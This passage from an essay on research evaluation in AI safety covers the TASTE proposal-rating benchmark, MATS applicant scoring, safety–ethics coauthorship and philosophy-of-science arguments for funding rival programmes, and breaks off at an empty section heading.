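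The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions. One question was how to anticipate attacks that a safety test had not covered. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 (a typical idea from a language model) to 5 (an idea worthy of an experienced full-time researcher) and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The schedule allowed about six minutes per proposal for working alone and four for discussion. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, who had not heard the conversation.

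| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All judgements | 53% | 49% |

The 53% agreement before discussion corresponds to a kappa of 0.06, barely better than chance, and discussion did not raise it overall. Agreement with the other pair rose only where a researcher was strongly confident after discussion, and fell where confidence was weak or medium. The 68% agreement among strongly confident researchers rests on 65 comparisons, so its margin of error is at least 11 percentage points either way. Two people who discuss a proposal can evidently agree on a view that another pair does not share.

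TASTE's headline figure of 77% human agreement covers only the 92 pairs of proposals that Baig and colleagues kept for the final benchmark. It doesn't measure how often safety researchers agree in general, because for each pair, one researcher had felt strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. Often no second researcher had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues drew a score for each from the other discussion pair and checked which was higher. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, they found 83% agreement.

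Agreement on these clear cases is a sign of some shared judgement, because the filter selected pairs using one researcher's confidence and scores, without checking whether anyone else agreed. But confidence was very unevenly spread. Two of the ten researchers supplied the preferred answer for 65 of the 92 pairs, and four supplied none. The benchmark therefore mostly records the taste of a few confident people, which their colleagues usually share when the difference between answers is large.

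Baig and colleagues also recorded the discussions and had a language model sort the causes of disagreement. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal. Ignorance of earlier work accounted for 9%, confusing text for 6%, and doubts about how far a proposal answered its question for 5%. More time would presumably resolve many of these disagreements, but fewer of the 23% that came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new cases, or the 21% in which researchers weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. The rest had other causes. These differences in expectations and priorities arose among researchers who all do empirical work, though they might be more expected between a theorist and an engineer.

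This community may therefore have no stable local standard, at least for proposals. If one of the ten had chosen between two typical proposals, a colleague would have been about as likely to disagree with the choice as to agree. A group like that could be friendly, hard-working and honest and still not be a meritocracy, because its members could not reliably recognise the merit they meant to reward.

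The evidence is too thin to settle this. Ten people are few, and they sometimes judged proposals outside their own specialities.

The reviewers saw only plans for empirical projects, so their scores are not evidence about theorists or governance researchers. People may also judge finished work better than plans.

The proposals were artificial too. Claude generated 80 for each question, and automated filters cut these to three, favouring those that resembled proposals by human researchers. About 72% of the scores the researchers gave were a 2 or a 3. When proposals are this similar, even good judges will often disagree about which is better.

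The AI models did worse than the answer key might suggest they should. Most scored within the range that guessing would produce, from about 41% upwards. The best, Anthropic's Fable 5, reached 60% only at its maximum reasoning effort and scored 48% at low effort. It was the only model that improved with more reasoning both when it compared two proposals and when it scored them one at a time. Swapping the order of two proposals shifted some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered its question, though the instructions told judges not to focus on this.

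These scores do not show that models have worse taste than a typical safety researcher. The researchers reached 77% only on clear cases, and after a conversation that the models did not have. Models also do much better where experiments settle who was right. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and 24 human experts fixed research problems and measured how efficiently they designed experiments to solve them. The best model, Opus 5.5, matched the best expert attempts with less than half the computing power. Choosing experiments for a given problem is a different skill from choosing the problem, but it can be scored without people having to agree on the right answers.

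### Peer review in other fields

Experts in other fields disagree about research nearly as much. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) cites an analysis of 48 studies of peer review that found a kappa of 0.17 for agreement between reviewers. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS sent a sample of submissions to two committees. One committee rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted in the first year, and about half in the second. A committee choosing at random would have rejected roughly three-quarters, so the reviewers shared only a weak standard.

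Pier and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, imitated the review panels of the US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research. Two reviewers' scores for the same application were on average no closer than scores for two different applications. However, every application in the experiment had eventually won funding, so the reviewers might have agreed more if some bad applications had been included.

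A test by Gong and colleagues complicates this pessimistic picture. They reduced 120 management papers to their research questions and theoretical framing, and asked 48 journal editors and board members to sort them into four tiers of quality. Raters barely agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.03 to 0.05 across the panels of editors and junior researchers. Yet the editors' majority vote matched the standing of the journal that had published the paper 42% of the time, against 25% by chance. A small language model trained on about 4,500 examples from the field's publication record matched the journal's standing 59% of the time.

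A field can thus have a fairly consistent standard even if any one member's opinion barely reflects it, so low agreement between individuals, as in TASTE, does not prove that a community has no standard. The standard may not be a good one, since a hierarchy of journals can consistently favor fashionable work. AI safety may have more trouble forming a standard than management research does, because so much of its work appears on forums and company websites with no comparable record of selection.

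### How MATS mentors rank applicants

MATS offers a way to compare judgement across several kinds of safety research. Its mentor groups, which it calls streams, used to review their own applicants. For cohort 10.0, in summer 2026, the programme scored applicants centrally before the streams reviewed them. About 2,200 people applied, roughly 600 advanced to the streams on that score, and about 120 received offers.

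MATS (2026) is a set of 31 analyses of this process and earlier cohorts. They list no author or publisher but are probably internal working documents, since they draw on confidential application files and recommend changes for the next cohort. Their tables are more trustworthy than their text, which is not always reliable.

For applicants to empirical research, the central score was

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

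where

technical execution = 0.50 × machine learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics.

A language model graded these qualities using rubrics. MATS then reduced the research skills grade by 15% or 40% if an applicant's experience was less relevant to the streams they had chosen. MATS also built one difference in standards between fields into its scoring from the start. The rubric for policy and governance applicants replaced technical execution with analytical communication, according to MATS's *B5 — Does the policy/governance rubric work?*

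The AUC is a common measure of how well a score predicts a yes-or-no outcome. Here it is the probability that a random applicant ranked by at least one stream had a higher score than a random applicant ranked by none. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. MATS's *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports an AUC of 0.82 for all empirical applicants, but this overstates how well the score predicts rankings, because mentors never considered the applicants who were screened out by their scores. Among those who reached the streams, the AUC was 0.68.

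The exact weights probably matter little. MATS chose them by judgement, and its *A3 — Are the composite weights right?* compares them with weights fitted to the streams' choices. Fitting cut the weight on machine learning engineering to zero and more than tripled the weight on mathematics, but it raised the AUC only from 0.67 to 0.71, even on the applicants used for the fitting.

### The spread between streams

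An AUC for the whole programme could hide large differences between mentors. MATS's *D2 — How consistent are streams with the central composite?* compares the central score with each stream's own ordering of its applicants. It uses rank correlation, which is +1 when two orderings are identical, −1 when one reverses the other, and 0 when they are unrelated. For n people without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

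where d is the difference between a person's positions in the two orderings.

Across 25 streams, the correlation between a stream's ordering and the central score ranged from −0.60 to +0.88, with a median of 0.20. Seven streams had negative correlations. The correlation was +0.71 for a joint stream from Anthropic and OpenAI and −0.52 for the Alignment Research Center's stream. This looks like strong evidence that mentors use different local standards.

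But each stream ranked only 5 to 24 people, and orderings this short vary a great deal by chance. If somebody shuffles five applicants at random, the correlation will be at least 0.60 in one direction or the other 35% of the time. For unrelated orderings, the standard deviation of ρ is 1/√(n − 1), which one can use to check whether the streams differ by more than chance would make them. The check adds up

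Σ(n − 1)(ρ − ρ̄)²

over the streams, where ρ̄ is their weighted average, about 0.15. If every stream followed the score equally weakly, the sum should be about 24. D2's figures give about 25. The check is rough, partly because some people applied to several streams, but it means that the dramatic spread in D2 could be almost entirely noise.

Preselection also makes the average correlation look low. Once a programme has removed the people with the lowest scores, the remaining scores are closer together, while everything else that mentors care about still varies. If r is the correlation in the full pool and k is the spread of scores after selection divided by the spread before, then under standard assumptions the correlation among the survivors is

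r′ = rk / √(1 − r² + r²k²).

If a score has a correlation of 0.5 with an outcome in the full pool, the correlation falls to about 0.28 in a group whose scores are half as spread out. A useful score can therefore seem to have almost no value when it is checked only among the people it helped to select.

Streams then narrow the pool a second time by ranking only the applicants they like. A stream that keeps someone with a low score has probably noticed a strength that the formula left out. If it orders its finalists mainly by such strengths, its ranking can even correlate negatively with the central score. Earlier selection may have had a similar effect in TASTE and in the experiment by Pier and colleagues, where it had removed most of the easy comparisons.

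Combining streams that do similar research gives a better test of local standards. MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* estimates how strongly each quality predicted that a stream in a given area would rank an applicant, with the other qualities held fixed:

| Area | Research skills | Machine learning engineering | Software engineering | Mathematics | Soft skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
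| Interpretability | +0.81 | +0.23 | +0.09 | +1.16 | +0.21 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | +0.10 | +0.31 | +0.14 | −0.11 | −0.43 |
| Control and oversight | +0.25 | +0.23 | +0.49 | +0.15 | +0.46 |

In interpretability, being one standard deviation stronger in mathematics roughly tripled the odds that a stream would rank an applicant. In the other two areas it made little difference. A6's commentary states that control and oversight streams weighted mathematics strongly negatively, but its own table contradicts this. Each area ranked at most 60 people and the estimates come without margins of error, but the contrast in mathematics is large enough to take seriously. It is evidence of different needs more than of opacity, because an interpretability mentor can recognise an excellent programmer and still prefer a mathematician.

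Mentors also respond to something the central score misses. Some streams tested applicants' research taste by asking them to assess an imaginary research direction. According to MATS's *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, this test predicted mentors' choices about as well as the central score did, with an AUC of 0.63, but its correlation with the central score was only 0.03. Each could measure part of what mentors want.

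None of this shows that mentors choose well. In three earlier MATS cohorts, information from applications explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later evaluations of their fellows. MATS also found that when mentors rated fellows on four qualities, a single overall impression accounted for most of the variation in the ratings. Even after working with someone for months, mentors may be giving a general judgment that they cannot easily break down into criteria.

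### Contact between safety and ethics researchers

Neither TASTE nor the MATS analyses asked people from one community to judge research from another. Contact between communities is easier to count. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords to classify papers and authors as safety, ethics or mixed, and mapped who had written papers with whom. Coauthorship is only indirect evidence of how communities judge each other's research, since people can read each other's work without writing papers together.

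The study's headline finding is that 83.1% of collaborations stay within safety or within ethics. Random pairing between the two groups would give about 50%, so the divide is real. However, the study's separate figures for safety (73.5%) and ethics (68.2%) combine to give 83.1% only if one leaves out collaborations involving people who have published in both fields. Those people make up 51% of the network, which covers everyone with at least two papers. The finding therefore describes only the other half of the network, who have published in just one field.

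The half classed as mixed probably combines safety and ethics less than that label suggests. A paper counted as mixed if it had a single keyword from the other list, and the lists overlap. For example, "AI transparency" counts as safety and "transparency" as ethics. Many of these authors may have no special competence in both fields, so counting them all as bridging evaluators would be a mistake.

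Roytburg and Miller also measured how many co-authorship links separate pairs of researchers. Within five links, 16.9% of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher are connected, modestly fewer than the 21.5% found when the labels are shuffled at random. Pairs of ethics researchers are connected even less often, at 15.0%. By seven links, the difference between the communities is no longer statistically significant.

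One percent of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, which has been taken as a sign that the links between the fields are fragile. But the figure is still 53% when the safety and ethics labels are shuffled, so most of this concentration comes from a few prolific authors who connect everybody, not from the divide between the fields.

The study leaves out preprints, forum posts and company reports, where much safety research appears. It therefore probably includes almost nothing from agent foundations, one of the communities whose work outsiders find hardest to assess.

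### What researchers think of one another's methods

In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring judgement across communities. They surveyed 93 experts in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 about research that collects data directly from people, through experiments, interviews or fieldwork. The experts rated how useful both these methods and methods without human participants, such as automated benchmarks, would be for four risks, including human extinction and the erosion of people's skills.

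For serious, current risks, sociotechnical researchers rated human methods 0.74 points higher than the alternatives. Technical researchers also favoured human methods, but by 0.32 points less. Governance researchers fell in between, and their difference from sociotechnical researchers could easily be due to chance. Technical and sociotechnical researchers thus differ only in degree, which is far from the contempt that 't Hooft and Anderson saw between branches of physics.

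The survey also found signs of unfamiliarity with methods. On a scale from 0 to 4, technical and governance researchers gave an average rating of 1.9 for how much uncertainty about methods had kept them from doing human research, while sociotechnical researchers gave 0.87. One technical researcher suspected that qualitative evidence was "easier to manipulate" than numbers. Technical researchers also collaborated across disciplines less than sociotechnical and governance researchers did. If people avoid a method because they do not know how to judge it, that is a kind of opacity, but a course or help from a colleague might remove it.

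Some of the harshest criticism came from people who knew the methods well. A governance researcher called existing controlled trials of how people interact with AI "really methodologically poorly designed", and a sociotechnical researcher thought some human studies were not credible. Outsiders who doubt these studies may therefore be right, even if they could not explain why.

The sample probably understates the divisions in the field. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference that exists to bring safety and ethics researchers together, and 77 of the 93 participants identified with more than one research area. The interviewees were probably also interested in human research already. Theorists who never attend such events might have given very different answers.

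### Telling noise from opacity

Most of the disagreement these studies measured looks like noise or ordinary differences of opinion within a community. TASTE found near-random agreement among people who do the same broad kind of research. The spread between MATS streams is about what chance would produce. The clearest differences between groups are that interpretability mentors prefer mathematicians and that technical researchers think less highly of human methods. Neither difference proves that one group cannot judge the other's work.

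Noise can also imitate opacity. Suppose two judges within community A have a correlation of r_A in their scores, and two judges within community B have a correlation of r_B. If the communities' underlying standards have a correlation of r_true, then one judge from each will on average show a correlation of

r_observed = r_true × √(r_A × r_B).

If the ratings of two judges within each community have a correlation of 0.2, the ratings of a judge from A and a judge from B would also have a correlation of only 0.2, even if the two communities had identical standards. An observer who knew only the correlation between communities might conclude that the communities did not understand each other at all.

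More judges would help to tell the two apart. If single judges have a correlation of r with one another, the average of k judges has a reliability of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r),

so ten judges with a correlation of 0.2 produce an average with a reliability of about 0.71. Averaging removes noise, and statisticians can correct separately for judges who are unusually harsh or lenient. It does not remove a difference between communities. Ten empirical researchers would give a funder a dependable account of what empirical researchers think of agent foundations, and the funder might still learn little about which theorems are good.

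An experiment could measure opacity by having judges from two communities score the same work and predict each other's scores. An engineer who can predict which proofs theorists will admire, but would not fund them, disagrees with theorists about what matters, whereas an engineer who can't predict this finds their work opaque. Anyone who can accurately predict both communities' scores is a good candidate for a bridging evaluator. Such a study need not take much of researchers' time. TASTE's judging took about 90 hours, according to its published schedule.

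## Why a field might back rival research programmes

If experienced researchers often disagree about which of two proposals is better, a funder who backs only one research programme runs a large risk of choosing badly. Pluralism, the policy of supporting several rival programmes at once, seems to reduce that risk. Philosophers of science have worked out when pluralism helps, but their answers depend on conditions that may not hold in a field whose communities are opaque to each other.

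### What pluralists want

Some pluralists ask only for tolerance, meaning that people with an unpopular approach can keep their jobs and publish, even if nobody else reads their work. The field then has an alternative if the favoured approach fails.

Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, argues in *Is Water H2O?* (2012) that rivals are most useful when they interact, by combining their results, borrowing from one another or competing. Satellite navigation, for example, combines Newton's physics for the orbits with quantum physics and relativity for the clocks, although these theories give conflicting pictures of the world. Antoine Lavoisier borrowed from a rival when he built his theory of oxygen partly on experiments by Joseph Priestley, who believed that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston. Mutually opaque programmes can tolerate one another, but they will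 struggle to borrow results they cannot assess.

Paul Feyerabend went further. In *Against Method* (1975), he argued that no single method governs science, because scientists have had to break every plausible rule at some point to make progress. Galileo, for example, defended the idea that the Earth moves when common observation seemed to refute it. Feyerabend's slogan "anything goes" was mostly a joke about people who insist on a universal rule. One theorist who commented on Byrnes's essay recommended the book to explain why agent foundations should stay unsettled for now.

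Feyerabend also argued, less notoriously, that rival theories help to produce evidence. His example was the endless jiggling of tiny particles in a liquid, which conflicts with the strict version of the second law of thermodynamics. Physicists could watch this for decades without seeing the conflict. They needed a rival theory, in which heat is the motion of molecules, to recognise it.

Being pluralist about programmes and strict about artifacts is closer to Chang's position than to Feyerabend's. An output standard is a rule of method, and a consistent follower of Feyerabend would expect good research to break it sooner or later. Supporters of the policy have to accept that risk, but they can reduce it by having few rules.

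### When to give up on a programme

Feyerabend's friend and opponent Imre Lakatos tried to say which programmes deserve to survive. He held that a programme has a hard core of assumptions that its members refuse to give up, and a protective belt of hypotheses that they adjust when something goes wrong. It is progressive if the adjustments lead to new predictions and some of these come true, as when Newton's followers predicted the return of Halley's comet. It is degenerating if its members only ever explain awkward facts after the event. An AI safety programme would be progressive in this sense if its assumptions led people to predict how next year's models will misbehave. It would be degenerating if its members kept having to explain why last year's models had not misbehaved as they predicted.

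Degenerating programmes sometimes recover. In 1815 William Prout proposed that the atoms of every element are built from hydrogen, so atomic weights should be whole multiples of hydrogen's. Better measurements contradicted him for most of a century. Then chemists discovered isotopes, and his idea turned out to be close to the truth. Lakatos therefore refused to set a deadline for abandoning a degenerating programme. He thought a scientist could rationally stay with one as long as its members kept an honest public record of how it was doing.

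Feyerabend replied that if people may wait, they may always wait a little longer, so the standard never requires anyone to stop. This seems right about individual scientists, but Lakatos was stricter about institutions. He said that editors could refuse to publish a degenerating programme's papers and foundations could refuse to fund them. To do this well, editors and funders must distinguish a real prediction from an explanation added afterwards, and in a mutually opaque field they may not be able to. The honest public record is more useful to them, because it lets an outsider check some of a programme's history without judging its hard core.

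### Ten researchers and two programmes

Priestley stuck with phlogiston after almost every other chemist had dropped it. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) accepts that Priestley was probably unreasonable but thinks his persistence was no bad thing for chemistry. Suppose the evidence favours phlogiston by 51% to 49%, and then an experiment reverses the figures. If every chemist follows the evidence, they all change sides within days and nobody explores the theory that is now only slightly behind. Each chemist has been rational, but a planner who wanted chemistry to reach the truth would have divided them between the two theories.

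A worked example shows what the planner gains. Suppose ten researchers can join programme X or programme Y, which are trying to solve the same problem. With n researchers, the chances of success are

X: 0.6 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ)

Y: 0.3 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ)

Programme X is twice as promising as programme Y, however many people join. If the programmes succeed or fail independently, and x and y are their chances of success after the researchers have divided themselves between them, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y).

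| Researchers on X | Researchers on Y | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.70 |

Everyone agrees that X is better, but the field still does best by sending four people to Y, because extra researchers eventually add very little to X. The tenth researcher on X raises its chance of success by less than a tenth of a percentage point, whereas the first person on Y gives Y a 15% chance. Y's success matters only when X fails, which happens 40% of the time, so that first person adds about six percentage points to the field's overall chance of success.

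The advantage of splitting disappears if returns don't diminish. If each researcher on X adds 0.06 to its chance of success and each researcher on Y adds 0.03, all ten on X still give 0.60. A seven-to-three split gives only 0.47, because each researcher who leaves X lowers its chance by the same 0.06.

Kitcher gives a general condition. Write the return as p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the best chance a programme could ever have and k measures how quickly extra people stop helping. With N researchers, it pays to divide them when

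ln p_X − ln p_Y < kN,

which means that X must be less than e^(kN) times as promising as Y. In the worked example k is about 0.69, so the field should split unless X is more than 1,024 times as promising. If k were 0.05, the limit would be about 1.65, and since X is twice as promising as Y, all ten should work on X. A very small difference in how people imagine the returns can thus reverse the advice. AI safety has no measurements of k, though a programme that is short of mentors probably reaches its limit quickly.

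Independence matters just as much. To simplify the algebra, Kitcher assumes that the two methods cannot both succeed, which is the best possible case for a hedge. The same seven-to-three split has very different value under other assumptions:

| How the programmes' successes are related | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| They never both succeed | 0.86 |
| They are independent | 0.70 |
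| Y succeeds only where X also succeeds | 0.595 |

The last figure is slightly worse than the 0.599 from putting everyone on X. Two AI safety programmes that both assume future systems will resemble current language models could fail for the same reason. A funder who supports both is less protected against failure than the number of grants suggests, and would gain more from a programme with different assumptions, even if its prospects were somewhat worse.

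The rival must also have a real chance of success. If Y's chance of success could never exceed 1%, sending one person there would raise the field's overall chance by only about a seventh of a percentage point, and sending three would slightly lower it.

Kitcher also assumes that everyone can recognise a correct answer when someone finds one. If the rest of the field recognises Y's success only half the time, the chance of a success that the field can use falls from 0.70 to 0.65, and half the benefit of the split is lost. If nobody outside Y can ever recognise its success, the field has in effect lost three researchers. A field that backs rival programmes therefore needs some strict standards for their outputs, because a programme's results are worth little to people who cannot recognise them as results.

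### How researchers end up divided

Nobody in science has the planner's power to assign researchers to methods, but ambition may help spread them out. Kitcher imagines researchers who care only about winning a prize and who each have the same chance of winning it as anyone else using their method. If all ten work on X, each has about a 6% chance. The first to switch to Y has a 15% chance. Others follow until seven work on X, with an 8.5% chance each, and three work on Y, with 8.75% each. At that point nobody gains by switching. The group's overall chance of success is then within a percentage point of what the best split would give, whereas purely truth-seeking researchers might all have stayed on X.

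This can fail when a programme achieves little until it has a critical mass, which Kitcher models with an S-shaped curve. If a programme needs four people to reach its full chance of success, a person who leaves X without others cuts their own chance of the prize from 6% to 4.7%, so nobody leaves first. Three people who leave together have an 8.4% chance each. Kitcher concludes that a laboratory head who can move a whole group may help a field to explore. A funder can do the same by paying for a team. If AI safety programmes have a critical mass, small grants to one person in each of ten programmes could be the worst way to support pluralism.

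### Staying divided for long enough

For most of the twentieth century, doctors blamed peptic ulcers on stomach acid. Two bacteriologists had proposed a bacterial cause as early as 1875, and both ideas had supporters until 1954, when Palmer, a prominent gastroenterologist, examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living in the stomach. His stain shows the relevant species poorly, but most researchers dropped the bacterial hypothesis anyway. John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, treated ulcers with antibiotics from 1958, but he could not publish his results and was eventually fined. Robin Warren saw the bacteria in 1979, and Barry Marshall later drank some to show that they could make him ill. Warren and Marshall shared a Nobel Prize in 2005.

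Nearly everyone accepted the mistaken result of one large study at the same time, and after that hardly anyone was producing the evidence that could have corrected it. This could happen without anyone behaving badly.

Zollman (2007) studied this kind of error with a simulation. Each simulated researcher repeatedly chooses between two treatments. Everyone knows that treatment A works half the time. Treatment B is new, and works either slightly more or slightly less often than A. A researcher who thinks B is probably better uses it on a batch of patients, then combines the results with those of a few colleagues to update that belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities. If B is better but bad luck makes everyone doubt it, they all go back to A. Results from A contain no information about B, so the group never finds out that it was wrong.

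Zollman compared groups in which all researchers see each other's results with rings in which each sees only the results of two neighbours. The rings were slower but more often right, because a run of misleading results did not reach everyone before some had gathered better evidence. The benefit comes from what philosophers call transient diversity, which *Theory-choice, transient diversity and the efficiency of scientific inquiry* describes as exploring rival theories in parallel for long enough to identify the best one and converge on it.

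Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, ran the simulation with a much wider range of settings and found that telling scientists to talk to one another less is bad advice. In Zollman's version, B worked 50.1% of the time, which makes it extremely hard to tell apart from A. When Rosenstock and colleagues raised the figure to 51%, with six researchers and batches of 1,000 patients, the ring's advantage shrank to about two percentage points. At 53% it had effectively vanished. With 100 researchers and the original 50.1%, the fully connected group was right 99.1% of the time and took 20 rounds on average to agree, while the ring was always right but took 1,977.

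A real community cannot know whether it is in the narrow range where isolation helps, because that depends on how much better one theory is than the other, which is what its members are trying to find out. Rosenstock and colleagues recommend collecting more data, or having some people test the option that currently looks worse. They still think temporary disagreement is useful, because that result holds across many models. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* makes a similar case for groups in general, and suggests that stubbornness, noisy communication and sparse networks can help by keeping several solutions under consideration for longer.

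But combining these ways of keeping a group divided can keep it divided for too long. In a later version of the simulation, some researchers began with firm beliefs that took a lot of evidence to shift. Firm beliefs helped when everyone saw all the results, since nobody gave up on the better treatment too early. When researchers had firm beliefs and saw few results, many groups had still not agreed after 10,000 rounds.

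That combination looks much like a set of mutually opaque communities, each with strong convictions and able to use only a fraction of the others' evidence. If the comparison holds, such a field will have plenty of diversity, but the diversity will not be transient, and the field will fund rival programmes without ever learning much from the competition. A funder could do more good by helping the programmes read one another's results than by adding another rival. The simulations are far too simple to prove this, but they do show that disagreement has value only if it is eventually resolved.

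### Mavericks and followers

Another well-known argument for diversity has held up less well. In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg and Muldoon (2009) modelled a research topic as a landscape. Each point represents an approach, which is a particular combination of questions, instruments, methods and background theories. The height of a point represents the significance of what a scientist would discover there. Simulated scientists moved around a 101-by-101 grid, flat except for two hills, without being able to see all of it.

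They compared three ways of walking. Controls ignored everyone else and tried to climb. Followers preferred squares that others had already visited, and mavericks avoided those squares. Groups of ten followers never found both summits in 100 attempts, and even 200 followers did so only 12% of the time. Mavericks did far better, and adding a few of them to a population of followers also seemed to stimulate the followers. This suggested that a field needs both adventurous and conservative scientists.

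*Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson, 2015) reports mistakes in the code behind these results. Controls stood still 98% of the time on flat ground. The program also let followers move to a visited square that was merely as good as their own, when it should have required a better one. A lone follower on the plain therefore stepped to a new square, went back to the old one, and kept retracing its own path for the rest of the simulation.

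With the mistakes corrected, ten followers found both summits 79% of the time and ten mavericks 75%. Ten controls, who ignored everyone else, always found both. Alexander and colleagues also counted each type's discoveries separately in a mixed population. The mavericks had not led the followers to explore more. A group of 100 followers explored 23% of the significant ground on their own and 21% alongside 50 mavericks, so the mixed population's whole improvement came from the mavericks' own discoveries.

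In more complicated landscapes, the value of one choice depends on many others. There, copying a colleague's successful change sped up progress when similar approaches had similar value, but made no difference to the final result when their values were unrelated. Whether a mixed population or social learning helps therefore depends on the shape of the landscape, which scientists seldom know in advance.

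Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, attributes the original findings to implausible modelling choices and offers a different landscape model in which dividing explorers from followers does help, though with restrictions. Simulations should still not be presented to funders as proof that mavericks are valuable. The stronger arguments for pluralism are diminishing returns, independent failures and the finding that groups can settle too soon.

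### Working on an idea without accepting it

A funder can back string theory without believing it, as long as they find it promising. In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished between pursuing a scientific theory and accepting it as established. He thought scientists should accept the theory that has done the most to solve important problems so far, but may reasonably pursue a newer one that is solving problems faster, even if it has solved only a few.

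"Pluralist about programmes, strict about artifacts" is best read as advice to be pluralist about which programmes to pursue and strict about which results to accept. The strictness applies when researchers ask other people to rely on their results, so the two policies do not conflict. Someone can fund a programme that is unlikely to succeed and still refuse to believe it has succeeded until there is a proof to check.

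Kitcher doubts that the distinction is enough to explain why individual scientists should work on weaker theories. A person who wants true beliefs has a reason to pursue the theory most likely to be true, since work on a false one will probably lead to more falsehoods. Working on a weaker theory starts to make sense only when the person belongs to a community and somebody else is already working on the likeliest one.

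Even a researcher working alone might test an unlikely idea that takes an afternoon before starting on a likely one that takes ten years. Charles Peirce made this point in the nineteenth century, when he argued that choosing which hypotheses to test is partly a question of economy. More recently, the philosopher Will Fleisher has argued that features such as being easy to test can be reasons to pursue a hypothesis without being evidence for it. Such reasons help grantmakers, who can often estimate what a test would cost and what it would settle more easily than whether a theory is true.

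Keeping pursuit and acceptance separate is much harder once grants depend on past results. Suppose two programmes, X and Y, start with equal funding, and X produces twice as many accepted results per dollar, perhaps because its experiments are short. If the funder divides each year's money in proportion to the previous year's results, X will have twice as much money as Y after one year and 16 times as much after four, leaving Y with 6% of the budget. The funder will have used a standard for acceptance to make all the decisions about pursuit, even though nobody decided that Y was unpromising.

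A commenter on Byrnes's essay described such a loop in AI safety, in which research that is easy, publishable and convenient for AI companies attracts money and jobs. More people then have careers that depend on optimistic assumptions about alignment, and they produce more visible work, which attracts more money. The comment offers no figures, so this is a hypothesis, but it is reasonable because each step needs only ordinary incentives.

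Funders cannot ignore past results when deciding which programmes to back. Laudan's test for whether a theory is worth pursuing is the rate at which it has solved problems. A programme that has had money for ten years and produced nothing is less promising than it was at the start. But a funder can ask whether the record is poor for a programme of that size, age and kind. Five theorists who prove one useful theorem in three years may be doing well, even though one result in that time would be poor for a team running experiments. Judging this requires knowing what is normal for theorists, which is a local standard. A funder can therefore separate the decision to pursue a programme from the decision to accept its claims, but only if it understands the programme well enough to say what progress would look like at this stage.

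### When it is better to concentrate

String theorists reportedly think that some of their rivals' ideas are hopeless, and experts in AI safety sometimes say the same about each other's. If they are right, pluralism wastes researchers' effort. The worked example supports this objection, since a rival with a 1% ceiling is hardly worth a single researcher. But it is hard to establish that the ceiling is 1%. An expert may have found a fatal error in the rival's central argument, which others can check. Or the expert may only be rejecting the rival's assumptions, in which case a funder learns little from the verdict beyond which community the expert belongs to. Only the first reason would justify dropping a programme. However, a funder who never drops any will eventually spread people so thinly that no programme has a critical mass.

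Some people also object that there is no time. If dangerous AI systems will arrive within a few years, the field should put its effort into what is most likely to work by then. Zollman found a robust trade-off between a community's speed and its reliability, so this objection has some theory behind it. Kitcher's treatment of rival theories makes it more precise. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that the leading theory and its rival are true, adding up to 1. Let u₁ be the value of having had everybody on the true theory from the start, with an equal loss if everybody was on the false one. Let u₂ be the smaller value of finding out by testing both, and p the chance that a true theory overcomes its current problems if enough people work on it. Dividing the community is better when

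p·u₂ > (q₁ − q₂)·u₁.

Suppose the leader has a 55% chance of being true, p is 0.5, and settling the question later is worth half as much as being right from the start. The left side is then 0.25u₁ and the right side 0.10u₁, so the field should divide. If delay removes nine-tenths of the value instead, the left side falls to 0.05u₁ and the field should concentrate, even though the leader is barely ahead. If the leader has an 80% chance, the right side is 0.60u₁, so the field should concentrate whether delay removes half the value or nine-tenths of it.

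Short timelines are a good reason not to back slow rival programmes, but a weaker reason not to back fast ones. A tight deadline also makes the returns from adding people to a single programme diminish sooner, since an eleventh person seldom makes a project finish earlier. Researchers also disagree about the timelines. A funder who thinks three years and twenty years are equally likely has good reason to keep some programmes that would produce results only in the longer case.

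The objection that diversity shelters weak work is probably the most serious for AI safety. A group that produces nothing can say that its programme is young, that its critics don't understand it, and that a healthy field needs many approaches. Each of these might be true, and a pluralist funder has promised to take them seriously. Lakatos's refusal to set a deadline for abandoning a programme makes the problem harder. Judging outputs strictly is supposed to solve it, but this works better against a group that publishes bad results than against one that publishes few and says the important ones are still to come. Such a group needs to state in advance what it expects to have produced by some date, because otherwise it can use pluralism to justify continuing indefinitely.

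### Pragmatists and their critics

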